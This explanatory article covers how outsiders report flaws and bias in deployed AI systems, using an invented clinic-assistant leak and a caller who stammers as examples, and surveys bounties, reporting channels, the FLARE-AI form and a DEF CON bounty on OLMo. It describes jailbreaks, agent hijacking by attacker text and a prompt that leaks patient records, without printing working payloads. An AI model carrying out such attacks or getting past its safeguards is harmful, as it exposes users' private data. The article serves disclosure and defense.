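# Reporting and repairing flaws and bias in deployed AI systems

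## What is a flaw report, and why is AI harder to fix than ordinary software?

A flaw report is a message from someone who has found a problem in an AI system to someone who may be able to act on it. The sender is often a third party, a person or organization outside both the developer, which builds the model or system, and the deployer, which puts it to use on people. Researchers, customers, patients and charities all send such reports. Companies need them because their own tests miss things. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared reporting form, argues that developers and deployers cannot find every critical flaw in a general-purpose system, particularly once people use it in settings that nobody considered during development.

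In an invented example, a chain of clinics uses an AI assistant to book appointments by chat and phone. A security researcher writes to the clinics that typing a certain sentence into the chat makes the assistant display another patient's name, birth date and appointment. The researcher includes the sentence, the time and a screenshot. The same week, a man who stammers writes that the assistant keeps interrupting him on the phone and then hangs up, and that two friends from his support group have had the same problem. He has no recording and does not know which company made the assistant.

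| Term | Meaning | The leaked record | The caller who stammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Any condition or behavior of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects; the broadest term | Yes: it breaks any privacy policy | Yes, if the clinics intend, even without writing it down, that every patient can book |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that someone could exploit to cause harm | Yes: anyone who learns the sentence can collect records | No: it gives an attacker nothing |
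| Hazard | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident | Yes | Yes: a patient may go without care |
| Incident | An event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already happened | Yes: the researcher has seen a stranger's record | Yes, if a dropped call has already cost someone an appointment |
| Bias | A systematic difference in errors or outcomes between groups of people that lacks a good reason | No | Perhaps; three callers cannot settle it |

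People in the field do not use these words uniformly. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, but note that safety engineers tend to write "hazard" and security specialists "vulnerability". Their form also includes a question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, which is a more useful distinction. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the model's defined intent and scope. Flaws are therefore judged against the developer's documentation, and if it never mentions speech disorders, the caller has little basis for claiming that the assistant is flawed. Cattell and colleagues propose widening a model's scope when an unforeseen use becomes common, which would help him somewhat.

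The definition with the most institutional backing is narrower. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, a public catalog of security holes that the nonprofit MITRE manages, reserves "vulnerability" for weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The leak clearly qualifies, but Cattell and colleagues observe that many serious bias reports do not. The stammering man's report may therefore be entirely accurate and still fall outside a process that software companies built for leaks and break-ins.

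### From discovery to disclosure

That process has an established order. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC) has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, and *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* collects what CERT/CC's staff have learned. The guide's chapter *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts an international standard, and its sequence of phases also fits AI with small changes.

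Discovery happens when the researcher sees the stranger's record, or when the caller learns that his friends have the same trouble. At intake, the report reaches someone whose job is to receive it, at the developer, the deployer, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC. A coordinator can step in when several companies have to act or when a company does not answer. The caller wrote to the clinics, which did not build the assistant and may have to pass his letter on.

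Triage means sorting reports by validity, severity and urgency, and the leak ranks first. Staff then try to reproduce the problem, which means making it happen again. The two steps overlap because it is hard to judge a problem without seeing it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* lists the usual obstacles, including reports with too little detail to reproduce the problem and reports of problems the company already knows about.

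Remediation is any step that removes a flaw or reduces its harm, such as adding a filter, retraining the model or withdrawing it. Someone then has to check that the remedy works. CERT/CC gives the reporter a role in confirming the fix, but the reporter can do this only if the company says what it changed and allows another test. Disclosure, when the public learns of the flaw and the remedy, usually comes after this check. If the software runs on people's own machines, someone must still install the patch.

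In practice, CERT/CC notes, stages can occur out of order or recur, for instance when each of several recipients has to validate the same report. Its guide reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking, which are what they should do about the flaw and who else needs to know. The case closes when no one has anything left to do and no one else needs to know.

### What software security had already worked out

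Locksmiths argued in the nineteenth century about whether to publish the weaknesses of locks, and people who work on software later had the same argument about security flaws. Under full disclosure, whoever finds a flaw publishes everything about it as early as possible. Supporters argue that criminals may already know about the flaw, that users can protect themselves only if they know too, and that companies fix things faster under pressure from customers. Opponents answer that most users can do nothing until a patch exists, while unskilled attackers get ready-made instructions. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, attacked full disclosure as "information anarchy". His side called its alternative "responsible disclosure", which implied that full disclosure was irresponsible, and Microsoft later asked people to say "coordinated" instead.

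Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public after they have had time to act. A company can stall, and a deadline limits how long. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in its own and other companies' products, gives a vendor 90 days and then publishes. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits up to 30 more days so that people can install it. Tim Willis (2021), of Project Zero, acknowledged the fear that quick publication invites opportunistic attacks, but judged that the details help defenders more than attackers.

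In July 2025 Google's Project Zero team began a trial of a stronger disclosure policy. About a week after reporting a vulnerability, it names the vendor, the product and the deadline but withholds the technical details. Willis (2025) explained that the maker of a component, such as a chip driver, often has a fix that the companies using the component in their products have not yet adopted. Early notice prompts those companies to ask about the fix. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), welcomed the pressure on vendors but warned that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. Schneier also pointed out that Google profits when customers lose confidence in its competitors. In general, the evidence leans in favor of pressuring vendors. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which disclosure by outsiders greatly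 accelerated companies' patches.

A bug bounty is a program that encourages outsiders to look for flaws by paying them for valid reports. Netscape ran an early one in 1995 for its web browser. The rules set out what researchers may test and nearly always include a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers or close their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the rules. A bias bounty pays for evidence of bias. Twitter's contest over its image-cropping algorithm was an early example.

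Paying people to report flaws also attracts invalid reports. An estimated 50 to 70 percent of reports on HackerOne, the largest bounty platform, were invalid well before language models could write a plausible report in seconds. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software on October 1, 2026. Google blamed automated submissions, the vast majority of which were invalid. Reports made before that date still count, and Google has promised an update in early 2027. The code-hosting company GitHub had already split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a similar flood, which Hale (2026) described in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. AI developers who adopt the bounty model now may face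 the same problem.

### What changes when the product is a learned model

Specialists disagree about how much needs to change. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) describe the two positions in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of AI companies' disclosure policies. One position is that AI needs new disclosure rules because ordinary software follows instructions that people wrote, while a model follows probabilistic rules that it learned from data. The other is that only outcomes matter, so a command that exposes private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. For the leak at the clinics, the outcome view is surely right, since anyone can see that the report is urgent without knowing how machine learning works. But that view is less useful to the engineer who has to reproduce and stop the leak, and even less useful for handling the caller's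 complaint.

The first difficulty is reproducing the flaw, because a model's outputs vary from run to run. Suppose the researcher's sentence produces a leak once in 50 attempts. A reviewer who tries it 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67), and would need about 150 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the leak. For the same reason, 20 clean runs after a repair prove very little. Ordinary programs have intermittent bugs too, but an engineer can usually trace one to a definite cause, such as two processes writing to the same file.

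Developers also have to decide what counts as a failure, since everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. A report that one unwanted email got through is nearly useless to the developer, and even thousands of missed emails may prompt only a routine update of the training data. But a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is valuable. They place failures on a spectrum, from those a developer cannot accept even once to those that become an issue only in aggregate, over billions of data points, and they see no way to decide where a given failure falls except case by case.

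An engineer repairing ordinary software can usually trace a flaw to a specific piece of code. An SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form, works because some code passes the text along unchecked, and an engineer can rewrite that code. A large model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that were adjusted together in training, and there is often no single faulty line to rewrite. The options that Cattell and colleagues list are retraining the model, modifying its architecture or redefining its purpose. All of these take more work than a patch, and retraining can disturb behavior that was fine before.

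Some apparent model flaws are easier to fix, because the model is only part of the product. The clinics' assistant also has a speech recognizer, written instructions from the deployer, filters on its output and a connection to the patient database. If that connection gives the model records it doesn't need, removing the access is ordinary software work. But someone first has to find out which part is at fault. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, since laws differ. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name, and users often could not supply the rest anyway. Most consumer models run on a company's own servers, where outsiders cannot see the version or reproduce the old behavior once the company changes something. However, CERT/CC finds that companies that host their software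 as a service can often get a fix to most customers quickly.

A flaw may also be common to many companies' models. Longpre and colleagues call these universal flaws. CERT/CC ran into an extreme case when it issued a notice about classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. All such classifiers are open to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to force a wrong answer. CERT/CC had no clear party to notify, because the inventors of gradient descent cannot repair other people's products and there is no list of the products that use it. Ordinary software also has shared components, but each generally has a maintainer who can write one patch for everybody.

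Better routing of flaw reports would help alert the affected companies, though each may still have to devise its own fix. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centers that tag each report, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports about its Llama 3.3 model. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes the FLARE-AI website, which already lets a person send one report to several bodies that can then coordinate among the affected vendors.

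Bias is the hardest flaw to capture in a report, because it usually shows only across many cases. One screenshot is enough to prove the leak, but the caller's three examples show only that the assistant failed three people. He heard about them because they had trouble, and friends whose calls went smoothly had no reason to mention it. Establishing bias requires comparing failure rates. If the assistant drops 60 of 200 calls from people who stammer and 10 of 200 from everyone else, under otherwise similar conditions, the company should have to explain the difference. The caller cannot collect those numbers, and the company can but may prefer not to. Cattell and colleagues worry that an outsider can assemble a damning set of examples from a system that works as it should, and that a company can dismiss a sound report on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot verify. An earlier audit that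 found no bias does not settle the question, because it may not have examined people who stammer.

Even after a difference has been proven, its cause may still be unknown. One common cause is non-representative training data, in which some groups or conditions appear less often than they do where the system is used, or look different. If the developer trained the speech recognizer on recordings with hardly any stammering, the assistant may mistake the pause in a blocked word for the end of a sentence. But the clinics may instead have set the phone line to hang up after two seconds of silence. The caller can't tell which of these happened, and training on new recordings would not change the timer.

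## Where can an outsider report a problem with an AI system?

An outsider can report a problem to the developer, to a security coordinator such as CERT/CC, or to a public database of AI incidents. The two people who wrote to the clinics didn't have to know what caused the trouble, but each had to find somebody who would accept a report. The rules of these channels suit the researcher with the leaked record much better than they suit the man who stammers.

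Developers often run several reporting channels. OpenAI has a web form on which any user can report output that breaks its policies, and a separate security bounty on Bugcrowd, a company that hosts bounty programs and sorts the reports. Google runs its own bounty site and builds reporting buttons into its AI products. Anthropic takes security reports through HackerOne and concerns about its models' behavior by email. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, also takes reports about model behavior by email. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, of the AI safety program MATS, emailed the company evidence of a serious jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), he received only an automated reply.

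Among the coordinators, CERT/CC accepts reports of vulnerabilities in any company's system. The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes reports of security incidents, especially those that affect government or critical infrastructure. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws, also coordinates between reporters and the affected companies.

The databases differ mainly in what they collect. The AI Incident Database (AIID) gathers incidents that news media have covered. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) takes cases directly from users and files them under security, ethics or performance. AIAAIC, a repository built by independent researchers, catalogs incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. MITRE ATLAS focuses on deliberate attacks against AI systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of incidents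 and hazards and has drafted a common framework for reporting them. The public cannot submit reports under the framework, but some governments, including the Dutch, use it to share information internally. People use these databases to study how AI fails, but the staff who run them cannot change anyone's model.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of the most prominent channels, using versions of the forms that were online between July 2025 and January 2026.

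| Channel | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI content form | Policy-breaking output from OpenAI's models | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Google AI bounty | Vulnerabilities in Google's systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
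| 0DIN (Mozilla) | AI flaws in any system | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents, chiefly attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any system | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
| AIID | All kinds, once the press has covered them | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
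| AIAAIC | All kinds | 9 | 10 | No | No |
| OECD framework | All kinds, but not from the public | 7 | 29 | No | Yes |

Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. Nine offer some route to making the problem public, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organizations. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven fields, compared with 53 for MITRE ATLAS. The survey covers forms and published policies, so a "yes" under sharing means a process exists, even if it is rarely used. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers tell competitors about a flaw, even when the competitors' models could well have it too. Anthropic has since closed the program in the table and moved its reports to a paid bounty.

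### Five problems for people who report

Longpre and colleagues trace the difficulties people face in reporting flaws to five design problems. The most basic is that people do not know the reporting channels exist. Many AI researchers had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels or could not tell which one applied, and fewer still knew of CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Some people instead post their findings on social media.

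It is also hard to tell which problems a company accepts and which form to use. Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories, but its bounty accepts only three, while OpenAI has more than one form for the same kind of problem. The databases also classify harms differently. AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD could file the caller's complaint under three different headings, so nobody could simply add up their counts.

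Every extra field on a form helps the people who sort reports but discourages others from writing them. Longer forms also do not reliably collect the right information. Recipients said they need to know whether the reporter has already gone public or is about to, because that affects how fast they must act, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include that question.

Recipients rarely share reports with each other, so a person who finds a flaw common to many models has to contact each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling out forms for a dozen organizations could take a day or more. If the person stops after one, the other eleven may not learn of the flaw unless the first company tells them.

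Some evidence is illegal to possess. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a researcher who saves the image as proof or attaches it to a report may commit a crime regardless of motive, which lawyers call strict liability. Of the 12 channels, only AIID's included guidance on such material, although Google sends researchers to a separate form for illegal content.

### What developers pay for

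Security bounties pay the most. OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026, and a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns a base reward of up to $30,000. Exceptional cases can earn $100,000, and bonuses for good reports and regular contributors can bring that to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

Google opened a bounty program for its AI products in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the top reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as the Gemini apps. An attack that steals sensitive data earns up to $15,000. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives the maximum a researcher can earn as $30,000. Anthropic's security bounty covers only infrastructure and code. Its May 2026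 rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

Bounties for unsafe model behavior are narrower. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that are not conventional vulnerabilities. It covers hijacking of agents (AI products that act on a user's behalf) by an attacker's text, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways of evading account restrictions. A hijack must work at least half the time to qualify. Tom Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, reported that the maximum reward is $7,500. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI occasionally runs private contests on particular dangers, such as biological risks.

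Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of questions. But it accepts only jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats, and researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also has a channel for reporting jailbreaks that get hacking help from its Fable 5 model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that this channel pays nothing but is open to anyone, requires no non-disclosure agreement, and lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. They attribute its openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over its hacking abilities.

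None of the three companies lists bias among the things it pays for, and none of these programs resembles Twitter's bias bounty.

Developers mainly argue that such problems are hard to repair. When OpenAI started its security bounty in 2023, it said that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs", TechTarget reported. Its newer safety bounty retains some of that reasoning. A problem outside the listed categories may qualify, case by case, if it leads directly to user harm and OpenAI could take discrete steps to fix it. Google says that content problems need long-term work by several disciplines, whereas a bounty is meant to give quick rewards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this for jailbreaks, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of them after seeing a few examples. Companies also have to consider how many reports they would receive. A surge of AI-written reports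 led Google to freeze its open-source bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies want to avoid documenting dangers, because plaintiffs could later use the record to show negligence.

There is a fairly strong argument that bug bounties don't suit bias. A bounty normally pays whoever first reports a particular bug, and one report can rarely prove bias. This is a good reason not to pay for each complaint, but people should still have somewhere to send them.

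### Where the caller's complaint would end up

Suppose the man who stammers learns that the clinics' assistant runs on a model from one of these three companies. All three would reject his report under their security bounties because nobody can exploit the fault. OpenAI's safety bounty has the clause about user harm, but he cannot point to a discrete fix because he does not know the cause. Anthropic invites emails about safety issues and "similar concerns" if they contain enough detail for its staff to replicate the problem, but he has no recording. OpenAI's content form is open to ordinary users, but it is for objectionable output, and the assistant said nothing objectionable when it cut him off.

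Google would refer him to the reporting buttons in its own products, but a patient on the phone to a clinic never sees those buttons. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the thumbs-down option, they received no acknowledgement and found no way to track their feedback.

The coordinators would not help him either, because CERT/CC handles vulnerabilities and CISA handles security incidents. MITRE ATLAS is mainly for attacks, and his case did not involve one. AIID could list his case once a newspaper had written about it. AVID and AIAAIC would probably accept it now, but Longpre and colleagues found no process for sharing reports at AIID, AVID or AIAAIC. His complaint would be public and might help a later researcher spot a pattern, but the developer would learn of it only by checking the database. The researcher with the leaked record, however, could go straight to CERT/CC, even without knowing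 whose software was at fault.

### One form for many recipients

FLARE-AI, the shared form that Longpre and colleagues propose, accepts every kind of flaw in any general-purpose AI system. They designed it with advice from 49 experts at 32 organizations, and released it on July 1, 2026. The form has eight steps, and three yes-or-no questions open it:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
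- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

FLARE-AI does not accept reports that involve abuse material and directs people who try to submit them to the appropriate authorities. It sorts all other reports into four types based on the answers about harm and intent. The leaked record would be a security incident, because harm has occurred and an attacker could cause more. If the caller has missed an appointment, his complaint would be a real-world incident, and he would never see the questions about attackers.

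The reporter next gives contact details and names the affected system, or enters "unknown". They pick a broad type of harm and then a more specific one before describing the problem, since the categories help people decide what to write. Harm to individuals and harm to society have separate severity ratings. For example, a chatbot's flattery may seem trivial for one user but still be serious across millions.

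Six fields are compulsory: the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. The paper is inconsistent about whether reporters must identify themselves. Its technical appendix requires a reporter identifier, but Longpre and colleagues say elsewhere that they made contact details optional so that people could report anonymously. Reporters with more time can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw and files of evidence. Academic researchers suggested making the field for the likely cause optional, arguing that outsiders often cannot know whether training data or a system's instructions caused the flaw.

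The finished report is a file in JSON-LD, a machine-readable format with labeled fields that can link a model's name to its developer. Recipients can load the file into their own systems without retyping it, and FLARE-AI can convert it to the layout that CERT/CC uses. If a report names a model, the site uses the labels to preselect the developer and suitable coordinators and databases, but the reporter decides who receives the report. By default the site keeps no copy. This protects confidential details, but it also prevents FLARE-AI from seeing when many people have sent the same complaint, so the operators of the databases would have to count duplicates.

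At release, much of the site's routing was still a demonstration because, according to Zhu and colleagues, only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the others, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download. The site does not prepare the filings that some laws require companies to send to regulators. Carnegie Mellon University announced a link to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for handling vulnerability reports, where specialists review submissions and arrange disclosure if they think it is warranted. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to take part.

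Nobody had measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave that to future research. Their evidence comes from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. The sessions led to improvements such as the "unknown" option. But people who regularly report flaws are probably the easiest users to serve, and none of the groups Longpre and colleagues consulted was made up of ordinary users. The man who stammers could at least file his complaint through FLARE-AI, which would suggest the databases to him. He would still need the clinics to tell him who the developer was before he could contact it.

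### Legal risk and safe harbor

People who look for flaws also take a legal risk, because terms of service can forbid the methods they need. Bugcrowd points to bans on reverse engineering and automatic data collection. A ban on automatic collection could stop an outsider from making the hundreds of test calls needed to compare groups. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that merely probing a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies. A company could respond by closing the researcher's account or suing. Protection for testers is currently patchy, and Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) urges developers to protect those who test responsibly and to create bounties for AI flaws.

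Anthropic, for instance, promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules, but reserves the right to decide what counts as good faith. Researchers may exploit a vulnerability only as far as needed to prove it exists, and must not keep data they collect or use tools that generate substantial traffic. If the clinics' assistant were Anthropic's, the researcher who saved a screenshot of a stranger's record would arguably have broken the rule on keeping data, even though Anthropic also requires a working proof. The promise covers only legal action by Anthropic. The company does not promise to keep the researcher's account open, and it cannot prevent a prosecutor or another company from taking action.

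Research on model behavior has the weakest protection. Anthropic's safe harbor is for research on vulnerabilities, and its security bounty excludes the content of model outputs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that when a developer excludes jailbreaks in this way, testers cannot be sure the safe harbor covers them. OpenAI's 2024 Bugcrowd rules addressed this by extending safe harbor to research on model issues, though they offered no reward for reporting them. Someone testing for bias would probably gain more from that protection than from a small payment.

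Developers also differ over what researchers may publish. Google asks for reasonable notice but does not try to control what they disclose. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* sums up this policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Anthropic supports publication in principle, but its security rules require researchers to wait for written confirmation and set no deadline like Project Zero's 90 days. Participants in its model safety bounty need permission to discuss a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI requires a similar agreement in its biological-risk contests.

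Keeping a jailbreak secret until it is fixed stops criminals from using it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that, but argue that indefinite secrecy protects companies' reputations more than it protects the public. Indefinite secrecy may also prevent a researcher from warning other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic's ordinary security bounty expressly allows such warnings. Each developer's promises cover only its own conduct, so the researcher who wrote to the clinics would need a safe harbor from the clinics too.

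## How does a developer decide whether a report is valid?

Once a report reaches the right company, someone there has to decide whether it describes a real flaw. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a panel did this in public over two days in August 2024, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. The event paid bounties for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. The organizers had written documentation whose claims no model could meet, so participants had plenty to disprove. The 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

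The panel's members came from the Allen Institute and from UL Research Institutes, which worked with it on OLMo's safety program. They had to decide whether each report justified a change to the model's safety documentation, and they gave participants three criteria:

- Significance: is the problem important?
- Evidence: do the data support the claim?
- Consistency: does the behavior violate the model's documentation?

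"Consistency" is a slightly confusing name, since a report passes only if it shows a mismatch between OLMo's behavior and its documentation.

McGregor and colleagues compare judging a flaw report to a small peer review. The panel could not give all 200 reports that much attention, so it started with quick checks and saved the full review for reports that passed them. It returned most reports at the first stage because the flaw was not significant enough. Usually the participant had produced one example of a well-known kind of failure. Participants could revise their reports with help from volunteers. McGregor and colleagues believe the event would have failed without this in-person help, which someone filling in a web form at home doesn't get.

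Most participants tried to get past OLMo's guardrails and obtain harmful output. The panel then had to decide whether the output was harmful, which sometimes depended on the user's purpose or on a particular country's laws and customs. The reports also led the panel to discover a mistake by the organizers. WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests and answers, was supposed to block harmful ones, but the organizers had connected it so that it only prompted OLMo to try again, with an added instruction to refuse. Participants could not see this arrangement, so they could not have known whether they had found a weakness in OLMo or in the way the two models were connected. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation should describe how the whole system performs.

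### Why the panel changed its rules

Hackers are used to proving a vulnerability with one working example. An experienced security engineer at the event submitted several single prompts that had each produced harmful output, and the panel rejected them. He and others were frustrated. During the first day, the panel introduced two levels of reward, $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure.

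The $50 reward kept people interested, but it also attracted many single-prompt jailbreaks, which participants could mass-produce. At the end of the first day, the panel stopped paying $50 for them. To be paid for a jailbreak, participants now had to show a more general failure and compete for the $500. The engineer was frustrated again, but after several conversations with the panel he produced systematic evidence and won two $500 bounties, plus $1,000 for the best body of work, which brought his total earnings to $2,350.

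McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments, and would not have done the better work without the stricter rule. This is a single case reported by the people who set the rules, but the incentives plausibly had that effect. They recommend building a reporting process around systematic failures while giving limited recognition to single examples. GitHub now does something similar in its software bounty. If a report leads to a fix but shows no significant security risk, the sender gets company merchandise instead of money, which leaves much less reason to mass-produce such reports.

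### One bad output and a systematic flaw

Suppose a patient sends the clinics a screenshot showing that the assistant booked "next Friday" in the wrong week. The screenshot proves that this error can happen but gives almost no evidence of how often, because the error could affect one booking in ten thousand or every second one.

Now suppose a tester writes 200 ordinary booking requests in advance, runs each of them once and finds 30 wrong dates. The failure rate is 30/200, or 15%. A different set of 200 requests would give a somewhat different count, so the tester should also report a range. One common choice is the Wilson interval:

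(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.15), n is the number of trials (200), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is a range of about 11% to 21%, so an engineer can be fairly confident that the assistant gets at least one in ten requests of this kind wrong and has good reason to look for a cause.

The calculation works only if the requests resemble what patients ask, and the tester chooses them before seeing the results and reports every result. If the tester sends in only the 30 failures, the apparent failure rate is 100%. Adding ten successes for balance makes it 75%. Both figures reflect how the tester picked the examples, and an assistant that fails 1% of the time could produce either set of examples if the tester ran enough requests. Two hundred slight rewordings of one sentence are also a poor sample, because they may all fail for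 the same reason.

Rerunning only the requests that failed can lead a company to dismiss a sound report. Suppose a tester reports 30 failures, and every request the tester tried had the same 15% chance of failing on each run. If the company reruns only those 30, about four or five will fail again, and a careless reviewer might conclude that the tester exaggerated. If nearly all 30 failed again instead, something in their wording would probably be the cause, which would give the engineer a useful clue.

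At DEF CON the software logged every prompt and output, so participants could not hide their successes. Spot checks of the logs turned up several reports whose arguments did not match their data. But the logs did not show which outputs counted as failures, and participants had no tool for marking them one by one, so they had to describe their judgments in free text. The organizers' automatic scores confused people more than they helped. McGregor and colleagues consider a labeling tool the most valuable thing they could have added.

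The leaked record is different, because a single leak is enough to make that report valid.

### What the system is supposed to do

Whether a 15% error rate is a flaw depends on the standard it is compared with. If the developer promised that the assistant would get 95% of bookings right, the tester has disproved that claim, since even the low end of the interval is more than twice the promised 5% error rate. But if the documentation only warns that the assistant can make mistakes, no number of wrong dates would contradict it.

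McGregor and colleagues want developers to state publicly what a system is for, because readers can't tell from benchmark scores which uses the developer considers safe. For the event, the organizers wrote a new model card, a document describing a model's purpose and performance. It combined OLMo's benchmark results with a statement of what its designers wanted, and described OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model.

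A participant with a background in policy research noticed that this seemed to include legal advice. They showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, and that some of it was wrong or invented. The panel accepted the report and changed the card to rule out legal use. The Allen Institute had already ruled it out in another document, which the participants had not received.

McGregor and colleagues expect the change to make such harm much less likely among responsible users, and they point to two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had made up. Their expectation seems optimistic, because the panel changed only the model card, and a lawyer who never opens it is no safer than before.

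The case also shows how a developer can respond to an accurate report by promising less. McGregor and colleagues distinguish two ways of writing documentation. A developer can allow everything and then forbid uses that turn out to be unsafe, as the panel did with legal advice, or it can list the uses it supports and treat everything else as unsupported. A list of supported uses makes reports easier to judge, but it also lets a company reject complaints about uses that are common among its customers. McGregor and colleagues favor a mixture, and suggest that a company without the expertise to judge reports about some use, such as medicine, should consider forbidding that use.

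Two companies can reach opposite decisions about the same behavior. OpenAI's safety bounty pays for reports of attacks in which text from an outsider hijacks an AI agent. GitHub generally rejects reports of malicious text in material that users chose to give an AI tool, because the users decided to trust it. Both policies are clear enough for a researcher to predict how a report will be handled. The stammering man has no such policy to consult, but the clinics could hardly dismiss his complaint by saying the assistant isn't meant for patients who stammer, since it exists to take bookings from patients.

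Unlike the wrong dates, his complaint also needs a comparison group. Suppose the assistant hangs up on 30 of 200 test calls from people who stammer. If it also hangs up on 28 of 200 calls from other people, it works badly, but there is little evidence that it is biased. The hang-up rate is one percentage point higher for people who stammer, with a 95% interval from about 6 points lower to 8 points higher, so there could still be a moderate bias. If the assistant hangs up on only 6 of the 200 other calls, the gap is 12 points, with an interval of about 6.5 to 17.5, and chance is a poor explanation. Both groups have to make the same requests over similar phone lines, or the gap may be due to bad reception.

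The DEF CON event offers little guidance on judging such a report. The participants were mostly hackers with similar interests, and McGregor and colleagues say this probably helped the panel judge everything it received. Patients would report a much wider range of problems. The developer, unlike a patient, could run 400 test calls in an afternoon with volunteers or recordings. It makes sense to require that evidence before declaring the assistant biased, but not before investigating the complaint.

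### The flood of AI-written reports

The DEF CON panel spent two days on 200 reports. In 2026, companies that run bounties for ordinary software received far more than they could handle, largely because AI made reports easy to write. Their experience shows what happens when a triage team runs out of time, though not how many reports about AI flaws are valid. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, estimates that good and bad submissions both grew about tenfold, overwhelming queues designed to avoid missing a real one.

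In March 2026, Google began asking for stronger proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). This evidently did not reduce the volume of reports enough, and Google froze its open-source bounty about six months later. Markovic notes that the program covers widely used software such as the Go programming language, and that Google now directs researchers to its other bounties and to a program that pays for security improvements.

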